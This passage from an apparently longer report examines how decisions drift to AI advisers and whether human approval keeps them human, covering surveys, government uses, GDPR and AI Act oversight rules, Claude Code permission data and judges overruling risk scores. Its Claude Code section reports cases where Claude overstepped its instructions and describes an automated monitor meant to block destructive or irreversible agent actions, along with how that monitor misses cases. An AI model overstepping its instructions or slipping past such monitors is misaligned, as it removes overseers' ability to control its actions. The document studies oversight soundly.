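Models are getting better at a smaller version of the same judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared how well Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. A research project consists largely of such steps. If agents choose most of them and write up the results, people will set next year's agenda based on what the agents chose to examine, much as the farm analysts' four earlier choices determined their recommendation.

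### What executives say about themselves

Leaders appear to defer to AI more readily than their staff do. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work.

| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
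| Other staff | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey report, offers an explanation that fits Aghion and Tirole's model quite well. He says executives have to answer many questions quickly, and AI is good at producing executive summaries. Other staff more often need a specific answer to today's problem, and in those cases they can see where the AI falls short. In the model's terms, E is low at the top of the organisation, where formal authority is greatest.

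The survey measured trust, and Peck notes that it did not measure whether executives follow AI advice when much is at stake. Two other surveys provide weaker evidence. Futurism describes a survey of 200 British business leaders in which 62 per cent said they used AI to make most decisions, and 46 per cent said they relied on its advice more than on their business colleagues'. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, nearly 90 per cent said that AI agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). However, "some part" could mean a minor clerical task, and SAS, a software company that sells AI products, commissioned the survey.

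Only 66 per cent of those decision-makers said they trusted AI agents, compared with about three quarters who trusted generative AI in general. People are also more cautious about letting AI act in their own affairs. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers and asked which they would use for various imagined tasks. They chose no adviser 12 per cent of the time when the task was consultation, and 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. Such caution protects formal authority, but it does less to protect real authority, which can pass to AI systems through consultation alone.

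### One and a half million conversations

Extreme deference seems to be rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that they could give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

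Some people asked an AI what to write to a romantic partner across 50 or 100 exchanges and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Rates of this kind of reliance were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, the share with at least a moderate problem rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, though a change in who leaves feedback could explain it. Users also rated the conversations with such problems more favorably than average.

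The study is good evidence that most people do not let a chatbot make their life decisions for them. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because the researchers could see only single conversations. An official who asked for a comparison of eight schools and pasted the result into a plan would look like any other user with a routine task.

### AI in government

Several governments have used AI for work that shapes decisions without giving it authority to make them. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he quite often asked AI tools for a second opinion. The same year, the British government reported on Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In its first live use, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures in Scotland, it found nearly the same themes as officials did. Results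 this good could lead a ministry to stop paying officials to read the responses.

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, used a language model to mark contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancelling. ProPublica obtained the code. The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged over 2,000 contracts. The programmer said that staff were supposed to check the list and that nobody should simply follow the code's output. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, though it might have cancelled some anyway.

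ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials would still review and issue the rules, but the first draft sets the definitions and exceptions, and a reviewer with a short deadline mostly corrects the existing text. British caseworkers who use the Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews are in a similar position.

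These scattered examples show that governments use AI close to important decisions, but they don't show how much those decisions changed. Nobody has published a count of how often people leave an AI system's draft or ranking unchanged.

Utah has handed a decision to AI more openly. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

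| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

In this case, formal authority also passes to the AI system, in publicly documented stages. The AI system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake should rarely do lasting harm.

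The early stages can reliably catch only frequent mistakes. If the system made a serious error with one patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no such error in the first 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but less than a 1 per cent chance of none in the first 500. If it made one with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of none in the first 500. That seems acceptable for acne cream, but a state that used the same thresholds for heart drugs would be relying on luck to catch rare serious errors.

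### What makes delegation hard to reverse

Delegation does little lasting damage if people can take the decision back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not permanent loss of control, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Utah has all of these for now, since its doctors still treat acne and the state can end the pilot.

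Deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on AI, can happen without anyone noticing. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

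| Examinations without AI | Patients | Doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), and it appeared quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the highlights became less attentive without them.

But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the rate before the centres introduced it. In trials, such systems usually raise detection, so something other than deskilling had probably changed too. I would treat the study as a reason to measure deskilling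 elsewhere, not as an estimate of its size.

Programmers have noticed the same risk. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, some worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but still gets where they want to go with GPS. They argue that deskilling matters when people need the lost skill to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Judging a school plan is such a skill, and a director without it has a low E however many hours she spends on the files.

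Institutions also lose skills when people leave. A municipality that stops replacing its school analysts saves their salaries immediately, and for a few years the remaining staff remember how the work was done. Later it has to find someone who can do the analysis and also knows which buildings flood and which bus routes fail in winter. Much of this knowledge was never written down, and young analysts learn it by doing the simple work that offices tend to give to AI first.

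People also cannot take back work that happens faster than they can read. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. An automated system screened more than a billion of their decisions that month. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, they would have needed nearly 2.8 million hours, or about 17,000 people working full time. Anthropic could therefore return to human review only by having its agents do much less. A second automated system flags about 100,000 records a week for further checking, and people look at roughly 50 of them, IT之家 reports.

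Competition also discourages firms from returning to close human oversight, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, but the pressure varies a lot. A software company may lose its customers to a faster rival within months. A municipality has no rival waiting to take over its schools, and residents may well prefer a slower plan that officials can explain. Public bodies face more pressure from budgets than from competitors, so they should find it easier to take decisions back, as long as they still employ someone who can make them.

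### Two delegations that people reversed

In 2020 the pandemic stopped school exams in England, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which largely determine university places. The model relied heavily on each school's past results. When students received their grades on 13 August, about 39 per cent were lower than their teachers had proposed. Students protested, and on 17 August the government gave them the teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

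The government could reverse the decision in four days because it had the teachers' grades to use instead, which schools had submitted for every student before the model ran. The harm was also obvious, since hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning and could compare them. Even so, some universities had filled their courses by the time the grades changed.

The payments company Klarna took longer. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, while the assistant went on answering most enquiries. Klarna could do this fairly easily because plenty of people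 can learn customer service in a few weeks. School analysts would be much harder to find for a municipality that wanted them back.

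## Does requiring a human to approve keep the decision human?

With the English exam grades and Klarna's customer service, people took decisions back after a machine had made them. Many laws instead require a person to approve a machine's proposal before it takes effect. Such a rule is easy to write and easy to follow, but whether it leaves the person with real authority depends on what happens before they approve the proposal.

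### The rule against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An institution may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

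Because of the word "solely", an institution could try to escape the rule by having an employee sign everything. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned a woman down, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and argued that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

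The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, a phrase taken from the German court that had referred the case. In its own reasoning, the CJEU also described a score that plays "a determining role". The German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

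This comes close to a legal test of real authority. An AI adviser's recommendation on a benefit claim might count as the decision, even though an official signs the letter. But the evidence in the SCHUFA case was that banks nearly always follow a low score, which could be true of a bank that refuses everyone with a low score without looking further, or of one that studies each application and usually finds that the score was right. To tell them apart, a court has to find out what the bank's staff did.

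Article 22 also applies only to decisions about individuals, so a plan to close eight schools would probably fall outside it. The article may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 that would restructure it. But the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states appeared to have dropped that change from their version. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too.

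### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act specifies in more detail what the approving person should be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit, policing and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

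For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

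| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as tools for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

When the rules do apply, they may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 places the duty on the company that supplies the system, while the institution that uses it controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. That institution has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the article imposing it doesn't mention automation bias. A supplier might put a warning in the manual and assume that is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would be a mistake, because the act requires oversight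 to be effective.

Someone would also have to prove that automation bias had occurred, which is rarely possible from a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records, for example to see how long each approval took. They also point out that Article 14 doesn't apply if a supplier assesses for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only supports a human assessment. Yet automation bias arises exactly when a system supports a human assessment.

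Complying with the AI Act doesn't determine whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. An official may understand automation bias and have full power to override the system, but the decision could still count as automated if the official relies decisively on the system's output.

### A false sense of security, and someone to blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies provide "a false sense of security." An agency can point to the official who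 checks a faulty algorithm instead of having to defend the algorithm itself, which makes it easier to adopt.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. A municipality would have to test whether its officials can catch the adviser's mistakes before relying on them to do so.

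His argument is strongest when a government would not have bought the system without the promise of human review, and weaker when staff would use AI anyway, as they did in Tromsø. In that case, an unreliable human check may be better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to drop other checks.

The person who approves a decision may also be blamed when it goes wrong, even if they had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

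A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier but that the software kept misclassifying her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

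Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car for hours while it nearly always drove correctly, and decades of research on automation suggested that her attention would lapse. An official who signs hundreds of recommendations a week is in a similar position. The official has formal authority and most of the liability, but the AI adviser and whoever configured it mostly determine the decisions.

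### Approving 97 requests in 100

The best data on routine approval come from Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

The approval rate alone can't establish that people are clicking without reading, though it sounds as if they are. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of requests, and someone who never reads them will approve 100 per cent. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which requests deserved a refusal.

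Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

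An automated classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it happens, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so human approval would have added almost nothing.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, in place of most permission requests. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for permission. Anthropic made the change partly for safety and partly because an agent can work alone for hours without interruptions. Many users had also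 stopped waiting to be asked. About 62 per cent had at some point turned off the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

Anthropic's figures should be read with some care because it sells the product and gains from longer autonomous sessions. The testers were not risking their own work, and people protecting their own files might read more closely. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

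Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a colleague's work. Every customer gets the same classifier, so a type of command that it misses in one office will probably get through in the others. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

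This is strong evidence against relying on small, repetitive approvals, but it concerns dangerous actions, not slanted advice. A classifier of this kind would not have blocked the farm analysts' agent from arguing for one measure of productivity over another. Replacing human approval with the classifier may prevent database deletions without making steering any easier to notice.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, though, but not the agent's explanation, because it found that the explanation could lead the classifier to a bad decision. The same restriction would be useful to human reviewers, since an official usually reads the adviser's explanation first.

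Claude Code's users were also much more critical of larger proposals, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for a piece of work. This suggests that people who approve almost every command are still willing to disagree when the question is large enough to have an opinion about. It doesn't prove that users catch the bad plans, since some of the rejections were probably matters of taste and sending back a plan takes little effort.

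### Judges who overrule the score

In many American courts, judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. These judges are a good test of the opposite case because each decision is serious, they know things the score leaves out, and they have a tradition of independence.

Judges often overrule these scores. A 2011 law in Kentucky required them to consider a risk score and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default by giving a brief reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that 90 per cent of defendants would have been released without a cash payment if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29 per cent were at the first decision. Judges' habits changed at first, then gradually reverted over the next few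 years.

So a person who must approve a machine's recommendation can keep real authority. It is less clear that defendants or the public benefited. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule the lenient default for black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score, which means human review added a racial disparity.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured how well judges in another American court system did when they overruled an algorithm. This is hard because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so they used the fact that similar cases reach stricter and more lenient judges more or less by chance. For 90 per cent of the judges, overruling the algorithm led to worse results than following it would have, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen at random when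 to overrule it. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

That result doesn't hold everywhere. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse ones. An institution therefore has to check in its own cases whether the person or the machine decides better.

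"Better" can also be too narrow a standard. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high risk scores implied. This made the scores less effective at reducing crime, since young people reoffend more. But many people believe that a 19-year-old deserves more leniency than a 40-year-old. The score did not measure that, and deciding how much youth should count is part of a human judge's job.

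### What gives an approval force

The Claude Code testers and the Kentucky judges both had the power to refuse but used it very differently, which suggests that the circumstances of an approval matter more than the right to give it. Kahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army's training and rules created a bias towards trusting the machine, while the Navy's created a bias towards trusting the human. Neither approach was safe in every case, and with Aegis the harm came from distrusting the automation.

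Asking for fewer and larger approvals is the change with the clearest support, because the testers' attention faded so quickly. A municipality could ask its council to approve a handful of choices, such as how to measure cost and how long a bus ride may be, before an adviser ranks any schools. In the farm experiment, choices of this kind largely determined the recommendation. A council that sees only the final ranking must start again if it rejects it, whereas it could have rejected an earlier choice without doing so.

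Officials should also record their own view before they see the advice. This makes them more independent, and it could help a court distinguish between the two banks in the SCHUFA case. A loan officer whose own notes usually agree with the score may well be making the decisions, but if the notes often disagree and the officer still follows the score, the score is determining the outcome.

Officials also need time, and a lack of it is easy to prove. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on refusing more than 300,000 claims that a computer had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can read a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so that average is more revealing than any approval rate could be. Public bodies could record the average time their own officials spend on each approval.

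Lastly, people need to be able to disagree without paying for it. Suppose an official thinks the advice is wrong with probability p. Let F be the personal cost of following advice that turns out to be wrong, and O the cost of overruling advice that turns out to be right. An official who considers only these costs will overrule the adviser when

p > O ÷ (O + F)

If wrongly overruling the advice is as bad for the official as wrongly following it, the official overrules whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling is nine times as bad, the official has to be 90 per cent sure the advice is wrong. An institution can create that imbalance without forbidding officials to overrule, by requiring a written justification only when they disagree with the system, or by treating every departure from its advice as an error.

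An employer can discourage staff from overruling an algorithm. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, expected staff to keep patients' stays in nursing homes within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm had predicted. For a 20-day stay, that margin is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to STAT. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was only a guide and did not make decisions about coverage.
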